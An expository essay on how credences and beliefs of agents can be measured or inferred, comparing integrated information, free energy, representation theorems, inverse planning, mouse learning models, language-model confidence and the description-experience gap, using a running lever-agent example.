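*Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2016) defines extrinsic information, which experimenters usually measure, as the mutual information between neural states and external stimuli, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the second version of integrated information theory (IIT), which the paper uses, intrinsic information is the mutual information between a system's past and present states.

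Suppose a cell in the lever agent fires when, and only when, food arrives. If an experimenter delivers food on half of the trials, the cell's firing provides 1 bit of extrinsic information about food. If she delivers it on one trial in ten, the firing provides 0.47 bits. Extrinsic information depends on her schedule, but it concerns food, which intrinsic information does not. The extrinsic measure is therefore more relevant to a claim about the agent's credence in food. It isn't enough by itself, because she would get the same result from a cell whose signals the agent never used.

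IIT's equal weights are also hard to use in practice, because experimenters would need the complete table of transition probabilities, and a real brain will not visit all of its possible states while they are watching. Adam Barrett and Anil Seth therefore substituted the frequencies that an experimenter observes. Oizumi and colleagues found that the resulting measures can be negative or exceed the information in the whole system, and proposed another measure that avoids both faults. With observed frequencies in place of equal weights, the mutual information between successive states of the switch falls from 0.15 to 0.09 bits. This brings the calculation closer to a count of what the system has been through, although it is the experimenter's count rather than the system's own.

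### The same forecast with different integration

"Integrated" also means that the system must have its power as a whole. The test is to cut connections between parts of the system, replace the missing inputs with random ones, and measure how much less likely the selected next state becomes. The result comes from the cut that makes the least difference after adjusting for the number of connections each cut could affect.

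Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, uses this test to show that a system's forecast is little guide to its integration. Tanabe's two networks have three units each, and every unit copies the state of one unit with probability 0.75. In one network, the copying runs in a circle through all three units. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself.

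If all the units are on, the two networks give identical probabilities for every possible next state. All three stay on, for example, with probability 0.75³, or 0.42. In the circle, the least damaging cut breaks two connections. Two of the 0.75s become 0.5, and the probability of all three staying on drops to 0.19. The integrated information is then

0.42 × log₂(0.42/0.19) ≈ 0.49.

In the other network, one can separate the pair from the third unit without cutting anything that carries a signal. The probability doesn't change, and the integrated information of the three units together is 0.

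Tanabe calculates that, if the networks have the same preferences, they also have the same expected free energy one step ahead, 0.57 bits. He notes that the networks would make different forecasts from other starting states, and that a richer model could represent their wiring. His example shows that one can know every probability in a system's current forecast and still not know the system's integrated information. It doesn't show that IIT and active inference conflict.

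Tanabe also points out that surprise, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, equals the lowest possible variational free energy of a suitably chosen model. One can therefore rewrite parts of IIT in the vocabulary of active inference. But the equation holds for any probability, whoever assigned it, so it is no evidence that the system has a model or infers anything.

### Surprise under two distributions

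When the left lever delivers food, the surprise is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits, by the lever agent's tally. By the modeller's probability it is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. The complete figures are:

| Event | Surprise by the agent's tally (bits) | Surprise by the modeller's 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Food after left | 0.74 | 1 |
| Nothing after left | 1.32 | 1 |
| Food after right | 2.32 | 1 |
| Nothing after right | 0.32 | 1 |

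Calculating average surprise requires choosing probabilities twice, once inside the logarithm and once for the weights. By its own probabilities, the agent should expect an average of 0.72 bits of surprise from a right press, because it thinks the very surprising outcome will be rare. But food actually comes half the time, so if the agent didn't update its tally, its surprise at right presses would average 1.32 bits.

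The agent's probability of 0.6 fits the left lever's record better than the true probability of 0.5, which the modeller uses. Over the 20 presses, 0.6 gives a total surprise of 19.4 bits and 0.5 gives 20. The agent's figure fits better because the agent calculated it from those same presses. Over future presses, keeping to 0.6 would give about 0.03 bits more surprise per press, on average, than using 0.5. Anyone who claims that an agent "minimises surprise" therefore needs to specify whose probabilities are used to calculate the surprise and which events are scored.

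### Agents with a learned model

Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, put all these quantities into one simulation. Each agent has a round body and two sensors that detect walls. It moves around a racetrack, going straight ahead fast or slowly, or forward to the left or right. An agent that touches a wall can only turn on the spot until neither sensor detects the wall. It prefers observations in which its body isn't touching a wall.

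Each agent's model has two, three or four binary hidden variables, and the agent learns how they change by adding soft counts. Langer and colleagues had meant the agents to learn the rest of the model too, but agents that learned everything at once tended to settle into repeating a single turn, and their hidden states became unrelated to what they observed. The researchers therefore obtained the probabilities of each observation in each state by sampling, and let the agents learn the transitions.

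The measures they report draw on different distributions:

| Measure | Where its probabilities come from |
|---|---|
| Free energy | The agent's forecast, scored on the observation that actually came |
| Integrated information (four measures, from versions 2.0 to 4.0 of IIT) | The transitions in the agent's model, which it learned by counting |
| Multi-information (how strongly all the model's variables depend on each other) | The agent's model, including the sampled link from states to observations |
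| Success rate | How often the agent was clear of the walls in the simulated world |
| Divergence between actual and expected observations | Sampled frequencies compared with the agent's beliefs |

IIT, as its founders present it, applies to physical units that somebody could set and observe. Langer and colleagues instead apply it to variables in the agent's model, and none of the integrated information measures uses the agent's hardware or the racetrack's true dynamics. Their results concern how integrated the agent's picture of the world is, and the machine that stores that picture could have a quite different value.

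Langer and colleagues ran 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps and analysed the second half of each run. Lower free energy went with higher integrated information, and the relationship was stronger in larger models. With four hidden variables, it was strong for multi-information and the measure closest to version 2.0, and somewhat weaker for the version 3.0 measure. When they compared the newer measures with the surprise of individual observations instead of average surprise, the correlations were weak (between 0 and −0.3 for version 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for the main version 4.0 measure, and about 0 for the other). They conclude that free energy is related to the integration of information, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as IIT defines it. Olesen, Waade and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship in the results of an evolutionary simulation in *Phi fluctuates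 with surprisal* (2023).

Free energy was only weakly correlated with how well agents stayed off the walls. The correlation between free energy and success rate was 0.01 with two hidden variables, −0.08 with three and −0.11 with four. A few agents had very low free energy and a success rate close to 0, possibly because an agent stuck against a wall can easily predict what it will observe next. When Langer and colleagues left out the agents that succeeded less than 2% of the time, the correlations became −0.23, −0.31 and −0.20. Even then, an observer could have learned little about the quality of an agent's forecasts from how well it drove.

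Agents with lower free energy tended to have beliefs that diverged more from the overall frequencies of their observations. Langer and colleagues explain that an agent lowers its free energy by predicting the next observation, and the ideal forecast would give probability 1 to whatever comes next. On the eleventh press of the alternating lever, for example, the agent that counted totals gave food a probability of 0.5, its overall frequency, and had 1 bit of surprise. The agent that counted transitions gave it 0.83 and had only 0.26 bits. So an observer who judged the agents by how closely their forecasts matched the long-run frequencies would prefer the one that predicts worse.

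If counts can be beliefs, the learned forecast is the only quantity in these theories with a good claim to be the agent's credence. It is a probability of something outside the agent, it would change if the agent lost its counts, and a secret change to the world would not affect it until the agent received new percepts. Nakajima's internal probability would not change if the agent lost its counts, and a secret change to the world could affect it before the agent received new percepts. IIT's intrinsic information is not a probability of something outside the agent. The relative frequency of an agent's percepts qualifies only when the agent stores it and uses it to predict.

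The sampled probabilities in the racetrack agents' model are part of the agents' outlook because the agents use them to infer where they are and to choose their next move, even though these probabilities didn't come from the agents' own counting. Similarly, the lever agent's pseudo-counts contribute to its forecasts even though they didn't come from experience.

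## How an outside modeller estimates an agent's choices and beliefs

An agent's forecasts depend on counts and pseudo-counts that an outsider usually can't see. Suppose the modeller can watch the lever agent but can't read its tally. She might want to know how often it presses left, what rule it follows, or what it expects from each lever.

A modeller can easily estimate how often the agent presses left. It has done so 20 times in 25, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 21/27, or about 0.78, that it will press left next.

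The agent's rule is harder to infer, because many rules could have produced those presses. The agent could be choosing like a coin biased towards left, or like an urn that copies its own past choices, which looks the same as a coin of unknown bias. If the modeller also records when food comes, she can work out which lever had the better record before each press. The lever agent would choose the lever with the better record about nine times in ten, even after the better record switched sides, whereas the biased coin would keep favouring left.

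Even if the modeller knows the agent's choice rule exactly, she doesn't know what the agent expects, because the rule depends only on which estimate is higher. She would learn more from an agent that chose in proportion to its estimates, as the slime mould does under one of the candidate rules. If that agent pressed left three times in four, its estimate for left would have to be three times its estimate for right. But the estimates could be 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.1. To find out which, she has to offer the agent something other than the two levers.

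### Credences from bets

De Finetti's betting prices measure credence only if each extra unit of the prize is worth as much to the agent as the last. In an essay published in 1931, Ramsey described a way to measure values and credences together. Here is a rough version of his method for an agent that eats.

1. Find an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not. A coin will do if the agent is indifferent between a large portion of food on heads with nothing on tails, and the reverse.
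2. Use the coin to measure value. Call nothing 0 and the large portion 1. If the agent is indifferent between a certain smaller portion and the coin toss, that portion is worth 0.5. A toss between this portion and the large one then identifies a portion worth 0.75, and so on.
3. Find the portion that the agent likes exactly as much as a press of the left lever, when the lever pays either the large portion or nothing. If that portion is worth 0.6, the agent's credence that the lever will pay is 0.6.

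More generally, suppose the agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if an event happens and C if it doesn't. Its credence in the event is

(v(A) − v(C)) / (v(B) − v(C)),

where v is the value it gives to each outcome. (The lever agent sometimes picks the option it rates lower, so the modeller would have to repeat each offer and treat the more frequent choice as the preferred one.)

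The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of this approach in 1954. He began with an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. His main axioms are roughly these:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- When two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent ignores those states in comparing them.
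- If it prefers one outcome to another, it does so whatever the state.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
- It is not indifferent between all acts.
- It can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part would not reverse a strict preference.

Savage proved that an agent with such preferences chooses as if it maximised expected value. Acts with infinitely many outcomes require a further technical axiom. If outcomes have the same value in every state, only one probability function fits the preferences, and the scale of values is fixed apart from its zero and its unit.

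*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* points out that decision theorists have rarely separated the problem of justifying the claim that rational credences obey the laws of probability from the problem of measuring an agent's credences. A modeller who wants to know what the lever agent expects faces the measurement problem.

### Different credences behind the same choices

Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.6 that the left lever will give food and 0.2 that the right lever will, and food is worth 1 to it. Another agent has credences of 0.3 and 0.1, and food is worth 2 to it. The left lever has an expected value of 0.6 for both agents (0.6 × 1 and 0.3 × 2) and the right lever has 0.2 for both, so a modeller can't tell the agents apart by their choices between the levers.

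The modeller can try a third lever, which both agents know gives food half the time. This lever is worth 0.5 to the first agent, which still prefers left, but 1 to the second, which now prefers the new lever. The modeller can then tell the two agents apart, unless the second agent values food at 2 from the left lever but only 1 from the new one, in which case both agents prefer left again.

The same difficulty arises if she pays the agents in tokens. Say that the first agent has a credence of 0.6 that the left lever will pay, and a token is worth 1 to it either way. The second has a credence of 0.3, and a token is worth 2 to it if the lever pays and 4/7 if the lever doesn't. A bet that brings x tokens if the lever pays and y tokens otherwise is worth 0.6x + 0.4y to the first agent. To the second it is worth

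0.3 × 2x + 0.7 × (4/7)y = 0.6x + 0.4y.

The two agents therefore agree about every possible bet on the lever. More generally, an agent's choices stay the same if we replace the credence μ(s) in each state s with any other positive credence μ′(s) and multiply the values in that state by μ(s)/μ′(s) (Tsakas, 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*). Savage's theorem singles out one credence function only because it selects the description in which values don't vary with the state.

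That selection looks harmless for the lever agent, because it would be odd to value a token differently according to what a lever does, but Tsakas describes a case where it matters. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and his wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover within the year. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her credence in his recovery is 0.90. But she would enjoy money more if he were well enough to share it. If his recovery would make money worth three times as much to her, the same indifference implies a credence of only 0.75.

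Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas notes that early decision theorists mainly wanted to predict choices, and for that any description that matches the choices is enough. Economists later made the much stronger assumption that Savage's probabilities measure what people actually believe.

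Tsakas's own solution is to ask the wife about something other than her husband's recovery. Suppose he is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo, and she isn't told which he got. She cares whether he recovers, but given that outcome, she doesn't care which he took. Bets on the drug that count only if he recovers therefore reveal her credence that he took it, given that he recovers. Bets that count only if he doesn't recover reveal her credence that he took it, given that he doesn't.

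Say that these turn out to be 0.6 and 0.2. Her credence r in his recovery has to be consistent with the 50% chance of the drug:

0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.75.

Her credence that he would recover on the placebo is then (0.75 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.6, which is also what she would have believed if there had been no trial. The method works only if she expects the drug to make a difference and it has no side effects for her to worry about. Those are still assumptions about her values, as Tsakas acknowledges, but they are easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care whether her husband recovers.

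Others have proposed using hypothetical choices, or situations in which the agent can influence the state. Baccelli (2019) argues in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that a solution is possible even when the agent has no such influence. In a separate article on whether bets reveal beliefs, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. If so, a modeller who has only a record of choices can't fully solve the problem, however long the record is.

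### Which differences are real?

The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that one can also change the rule that combines credences with values. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends his example to a family of descriptions that all yield the same preferences. Here is how they apply to the lever agent, with food worth 1 and no food worth 0 unless the table states otherwise:

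| Description | Credence in food: left, right | How it scores a lever | Scores: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6, 0.2 | Credence × value | 0.6, 0.2 |
| Ten times larger | 6, 2 | Credence × value | 6, 2 |
| Zynda's (9p + 1) | 6.4, 2.8 | (Credence − 1) × value | 5.4, 1.8 |
| Powers of ten | 3.98, 1.58 | Multiplies credences raised to the power of the values | 3.98, 1.58 |
| Attitude to risk | 0.36, 0.04 | Square root of credence × value | 0.6, 0.2 |
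| Different values | 0.3, 0.1 | Credence × value, with food worth 2 | 0.6, 0.2 |

All six prefer left. With the full set of rules and values, the agreement extends to every act that the standard description can rank.

Some of these differences look notational, since anyone who knows the rule can convert 6.4 back into 0.6. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a "structural" view on which the first four rows describe the same state of mind and the last two describe different ones. On this view, having a credence of 0.36 and a taste for risk is a different state of mind from having a credence of 0.6. Constructivists, who think that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities summarise them, would say that all six rows are equivalent.

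That answer is consistent but hard to accept, because it treats the wife's credences of 0.90 and 0.75 as two descriptions of the same attitude, when she could reasonably say that one of them was wrong.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject the constructivist approach altogether. They write that we can represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes's choices maximise expected value until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and desires but leaves his preferences between acts unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he keeps choosing the acts that protect her. Because his preferences are unchanged, Savage's theorem assigns him the same credences as before the blow.

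Something similar could happen to the lever agent. If someone swapped its two tallies and also reversed its rule, so that it usually pressed the lever with the lower estimate, it would estimate 0.2 for left and 0.6 for right but still press left next with probability 0.9.

Meacham and Weisberg argue from psychological evidence that such cases do occur in practice. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Experiments have also found that people systematically violate Savage's axioms. Meacham and Weisberg say that rival theories approximate people's choices better than expected value does. Defining "credence" as whatever the theorem assigns would avoid this evidence, but then most people wouldn't have any credences, since their preferences don't satisfy the axioms.

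Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, accepts that the usual theorems assume too much rationality and offers one that assumes less. This helps with people who break the axioms, but not with Holmes. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees with Meacham and Weisberg that the theorems don't guarantee that the constructed probabilities match the agent's degrees of belief. He prefers to start from credences that aim at accuracy and derive rules for preference from them. Interpretivists could question whether the injured Holmes has Moriarty's beliefs if none of his choices ever reflect them.

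Meacham and Weisberg's argument seems decisive against defining credence by choices, but it is much weaker against using choices as evidence of credence. The modeller who offers the third lever learns something about the agent's credences as long as she has some reason to think the agent values food the same wherever it comes from, and she usually does. Meacham and Weisberg favour treating credence as a theoretical notion for psychologists to investigate, which is how most of cognitive science already works.

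### Working backwards from behaviour

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how people understand each other's actions as "inverse planning". A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer who assumes that somebody is a rational planner can run this in reverse, using Bayes' rule:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

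Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, give a version that follows the agent step by step. The observer considers what the agent could have seen, how that would have changed its beliefs, what it would then have intended, and how likely its actual movement was given that intention. She multiplies the probabilities of these steps and sums the products over everything she can't observe.

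The method makes the assumptions behind betting explicit, because the modeller has to state a prior for the agent's desires as well as its beliefs. Suppose she has no idea which lever the agent thinks is more likely to bring food, and is 95% sure that it wants food, not to avoid it. Whichever it wants, nine times in ten it presses the lever it thinks better serves that desire. When it presses left, her probability that it thinks left is more likely to bring food rises from 50% to 86%. If the agent's beliefs stay fixed and it keeps pressing left nine times in ten, her probability approaches 95%. The remaining 5% is the possibility that it wants to avoid food and thinks left is less likely to bring any. If she had started with 50% for each desire, she would have learned nothing about its beliefs from any number of presses.

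Fukuchi and colleagues have the observed agent do the calculation itself. Their simulated agent moves around a field with two apples and two pears, and estimates which fruit an onlooker would think it was after. The onlooker can see only the middle of the field. In one run the agent was after pears but set off towards the apples. The program at first gave a higher probability to the onlooker thinking the agent wanted apples, then lowered it sharply when the agent turned away from them. So an observer can be wrong about an agent's aim, and the agent can reasonably estimate that mistake.

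### Observing the observer

"Observing the Observer", a 2010 paper by Jean Daunizeau and colleagues, presents a general framework for inferring an experimental subject's beliefs from their responses. It uses two models. One describes how the subject learns about the world and what they are uncertain of. The other describes how the subject's beliefs and preferences lead to responses, and the experimenter uses it to make the inference. A companion paper by the same group applied the framework to the reaction times of people learning which sounds predicted which images.

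Keeping the two models separate also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the modeller knows that the agent has received food on 12 of 20 left presses and 1 of 5 right presses, but not what pseudo-counts it started with. She thinks it equally likely that the agent started with 1 for food and 1 for no food on each lever, or with a very optimistic 19 and 1. If it started with 1 and 1, its estimates are 0.591 for left and 0.286 for right, so it will press left with probability 0.9. If it started with 19 and 1, its estimates are 0.775 and 0.800, so it will press left with probability 0.1.

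| | Before the next press | After she sees it press left |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability that the pseudo-counts are 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Her expectation of the agent's estimate for left | 0.683 | 0.609 |
| Her uncertainty about that estimate (standard deviation) | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The agent's uncertainty about the lever, if it began with 1 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As before, the press is evidence for the modeller but not for the agent. None of these figures is her own credence in food, which is still 0.5.

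### Mice in a virtual corridor

Baniasadi (2020), in *Bayesian Modelling of Visual Discrimination Learning in Mice*, applies similar ideas to animals whose beliefs would have to take the form of counts. He reanalysed data from two earlier experiments, by Poort and colleagues (2015) and Khan and colleagues (2018). Each mouse ran on a treadmill with its head fixed, in front of a screen showing a corridor moving past. A grey stretch of random length led into a section 60 units long, with either vertical or angled stripes on the walls. The section with vertical stripes had a reward zone about 10 units long, roughly halfway along. If the mouse licked a spout there, it got a drop of soy milk. If it licked anywhere else, it got no milk but was not punished.

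At first, the mice licked often throughout the corridor. They soon stopped in the grey sections, but took much longer to stop in the sections with angled stripes. They also learned to slow down where milk was likely and speed up where it wasn't. The experimenters measured discrimination with d′, which is 0 when an animal responds the same way to two stimuli. All the mice began near 0 and passed 2.0 within five to nine days. For an animal with no bias towards licking or not licking, a d′ of 2.0 means responding correctly about 84% of the time.

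In Baniasadi's model, a mouse divides the corridor into states and counts how often it does and doesn't get milk in each one. It estimates the probability of reward in each state from these counts and a uniform prior, as in Laplace's rule. It also counts how often each state leads to each of the others. The resulting estimates determine how fast it runs and how often it licks, which are recorded in intervals of an eighth of a second.

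The mouse's estimates depend on how it divides the corridor as well as on what it counts. Suppose it has got milk in all of 20 vertical sections and in none of 20 angled ones. If it treats both as "stripes", it estimates the probability of milk as 21/42, or 0.5, for either. If it keeps them apart, its estimates are 21/22 for vertical and 1/22 for angled. Baniasadi takes the late change in licking as a sign that the mice began with something like the single category and later split it in two. An observer who assumed from the start that the mice distinguished the stripes would see the same licking as a strange failure to learn.

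A researcher can estimate the model's free parameters for running and licking by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable. The researcher can then compare how well different divisions of the corridor fit the same data. But Baniasadi chose the uniform prior and the changing states after looking at how these mice behaved, so the model's agreement with the general patterns in their behaviour is weak evidence that the mice have such counts. A better test would be to predict the behaviour of new mice, or the activity of neurons in the visual cortex, which the experimenters recorded at the same time as the original behaviour. Baniasadi proposes relating the model to those recordings in future work, and he leaves open whether the nervous system represents anything the way his ideal observer does.

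### Agent or device?

All these methods assume that the observed system has beliefs and goals. *Agents and Devices* treats this assumption as a hypothesis to test. A "device" reacts to its situation in some regular way, while an "agent" does what would achieve a goal, apart from some proportion of mistakes. The observer gives each description a prior probability of 1/2, then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well they predict the system's behaviour.

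In the test case, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. For the device description, the observer records what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved, which gives 24 possible contexts. She then uses Laplace's rule, extended to four moves, to estimate the probability of each move in each context. For the agent description, she works out the best moves towards each balloon and averages over all possible error rates.

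The scores for six paths are below. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gave to the path, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
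| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap of 6.9 in the second row corresponds to odds of nearly 1,000 to 1. For the path where the triangle switched balloons, the observer used a description that lets agents change their goals. Without that description, the agent score was 92.1, and the triangle would have looked like a device.

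The last row shows a limitation of comparing only two descriptions. The observer ends up 92% confident that a randomly moving triangle is a device, although neither description fits well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than both.

The verdict also depends on which devices the observer considers. Suppose she watches a fresh copy of the lever agent for 20 presses. Left has the better record before ten of them and right before the other ten, and in each case the agent presses the lever with the better record nine times out of ten. These presses are about 970 times more probable for an agent with the goal "get food" than for a device that ignores its history, but only three times more probable than for a device that can react to which record is better. Considering the second device instead of the first lowers her probability that she is watching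 an agent from 0.999 to 0.75. *Agents and Devices* makes a similar point about a thermostat, which is about as simple to describe as reacting to the temperature as it is to describe as trying to control it.

Even when the evidence favours describing a system as an agent, the observer may not be able to tell what its goal is. If there are only two levers, an agent that wants food and errs 10% of the time will press each one with the same probability as an agent that wants to avoid food and errs 90% of the time. An observer who starts out treating every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely therefore learns nothing from the presses about which goal the agent has. To rule out the second possibility, the observer has to assume that agents usually succeed in choosing what they think best.

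### Credences in language models

Researchers who attribute credences to language models can measure several quantities, which may differ even for a single question. A model might state that it is 90% confident in an answer, give that answer in seven out of ten samples, and assign a probability of 0.5 to the words that express it. Different wordings of the same answer split the output probability, while agreement across samples also depends on the sampling settings and on whether the model reasons before it answers. The philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that scientists generally mean these attributions literally, and that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven. They add that current methods may not track these credences even if they exist. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read their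 answers. The readers tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Researchers can check which of a model's figures best predicts whether its answers are right, but that figure need not be the model's own credence. Similarly, the modeller's 0.5 predicts the levers better than the lever agent's 0.6 but isn't the agent's credence.

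## Why the agent's counts and the modeller's figures disagree

The lever agent's tally gives a probability of 0.2 for food after a right press, while the modeller's figure is 0.5. The agent may have made a mistake, it may lack information that the modeller has, or it may be right about a different quantity.

Here the agent has had bad luck, though not unusually bad. A lever that gives a reward with probability 0.5 will give at most one reward in five presses about 19% of the time. The agent counted correctly, but its figure differs from the modeller's because only the modeller knows how the lever works. Other disagreements are more systematic.

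### Rare events in small samples

Suppose a lever gives a reward with probability 0.1. The probability that it gives none in seven presses is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Nearly half of the agents that press it seven times will therefore have a relative frequency of 0, and the rest will have at least 1/7, or about 0.14. Their frequencies average 0.1, but no single agent can have a frequency of exactly 0.1 after seven presses.

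Longer samples are still lopsided. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, about 285 will see the rare outcome exactly twice, which is the expected number, while 323 will see it more often and 392 less often. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this calculation to help explain an experiment with 100 students in Haifa. Half read descriptions of two options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs. Each student did this for three of the six problems below and made one choice for real money in each. Every figure comes from 25 people, and the payoff is 0 whenever the stated one doesn't occur.

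| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the higher after a description | Chose the higher after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 with probability 0.8 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| Win 4 with probability 0.2 | Win 3 with probability 0.25 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | Lose 32 with probability 0.1 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | Lose 4 with probability 0.8 | 28% | 56% |
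| Win 32 with probability 0.1 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 with probability 0.025 | Win 3 with probability 0.25 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and every difference except the one in the second row was statistically significant. People who read the descriptions chose as if rare outcomes mattered more than their probabilities warranted, while people who sampled chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than warranted.

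The samples were small, with a median of 15 draws per problem across both buttons. In the fifth problem, the median person drew seven times from the button that sometimes paid 32, and 18 of the 25 people never saw it pay. Only one of the 19 people who saw the 32 less often than expected from its probability chose that button, compared with four of the other six.

The 18 people had drawn only 0s from that button, and the other button paid 3, so they chose well by their own records. It would be misleading to say that they gave too little weight to a probability of 0.1, because they had no such probability. They lacked information, and pseudo-counts would not necessarily have supplied it, since nobody had told them that a payoff of 32 was possible. Hertwig and colleagues say only that people choose "as if" they underweight rare events.

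### What remains when the samples match

If missing information explained the whole gap, it would disappear once people's samples matched the descriptions. According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that the gap is due to sampling error, whereas the original experimenters had called for a separate theory of choice from experience.

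The largest body of evidence comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which combined 80 datasets, with about 45,000 choices after sampling and 31,000 after descriptions. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, and about 20 points when one option was risky and the other safe. The median sample was 20 draws. People missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials, and the frequencies they saw accurately tracked the true probabilities in only 1%. A later reanalysis of 55 of these datasets, *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, counted 1,065,753 draws before 40,081 decisions, or about 27 per decision, so some people must have searched for much longer than the median.

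Researchers have tried to reduce or remove the sampling error in several ways:

| Method | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Describe to one person the frequencies that another person saw | 4.8 and 10 |
| Pay people more, so that they sample more | 13 |
| Require a large sample | 14.8, 14.8 and 19.8 |
| Require a large sample, drawn without replacement | 18.7 and 22.7 |
| Steer the draws so that frequencies stay close to the probabilities | 4.1 and 26.1 |
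| Compare only trials where the sample happened to match | 3.5 |

Wulff and colleagues put the weighted average at 14.8 points. Experiments that control the sample mostly pair a risky option with a safe one, so it makes more sense to compare this average with the 20-point gap than with the 9.7-point gap. By that comparison, most of the gap remains when the sample is controlled.

The first method is the most direct, because it replaces the true probabilities in the description with the frequencies that someone actually saw. The remaining gap is fairly small, partly for a trivial reason. If someone drew only zeros from the button that can pay 32, the matching description offers a choice between 0 for certain and 3 for certain, and everybody takes the 3. Wulff and colleagues therefore also looked for ordinary trials in which the frequencies fell within 10% of the true probabilities (between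 9% and 11% for a probability of 10%). The gap remained in the 3,681 trials they found, and it appeared in five of the six problems that had enough of these trials to analyse separately.

Even a sample whose frequency exactly matches the described probability doesn't give a person the same information. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, distinguish how people receive information from whether they receive a population probability or a sample frequency. Someone who reads "0.1" knows the chance, while someone who has seen two successes in 20 draws has to estimate it. Under Laplace's rule, their estimate is 3/22, or 0.136, with a standard deviation of 0.07. This higher estimate would make a rare prize more attractive to people who sample, but they choose it less often than people who read the description. Uncertainty about the chance would have to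 affect their choices in some other way to explain the gap.

The remaining gap also doesn't show which group is making the mistake, since people might be overreacting to the stated 0.1. Wulff and colleagues reviewed attempts to estimate how much weight people give to the frequencies they have seen. Twelve analyses found that people underweight rare events, 14 found that they overweight them, and the other six fell in between or were inconclusive.

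People who sample tend to follow their own records. When people chose from a description, a median of 55% of choices favoured the option with the higher expected value. When they chose after sampling, 66% favoured the option with the higher average in their own sample if that sample contained every possible outcome, and 89% did if it missed any. Small samples may make choices easier by exaggerating the difference between options. The typical difference between the two options' averages was about 40% in the samples and 19% in the descriptions. The lever agent's record also exaggerates, making one of two equal levers look three times as good as the other.

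### The hot stove effect

Small samples vary in both directions, so the frequencies they produce are still correct on average. That is no longer true when an agent's results determine how much more it samples. Suppose that an agent tries a lever with a chance of 0.5 once, and tries it again only if it paid. Four agents with representative luck would have these records:

| Agent | Results | Relative frequency |
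|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0 |
| B | Nothing | 0 |
| C | Food, nothing | 0.5 |
| D | Food, food | 1 |

The four agents' frequencies average 0.375. A modeller who pools their presses gets 0.5, because the agents pressed six times in total and got food three times. Both averages are correct, but the first is the average agent's record and the second is how often the lever gives food. The first is lower because agents with bad luck at the start never discover that it was luck, while agents with good luck get a second result that may correct their first impression.

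Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, or on a cold one. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell (2023), in *The Hot Stove Effect*, give the example of restaurants. People go back to the ones they like, so they find out when they have overrated a restaurant but rarely when they have underrated one.

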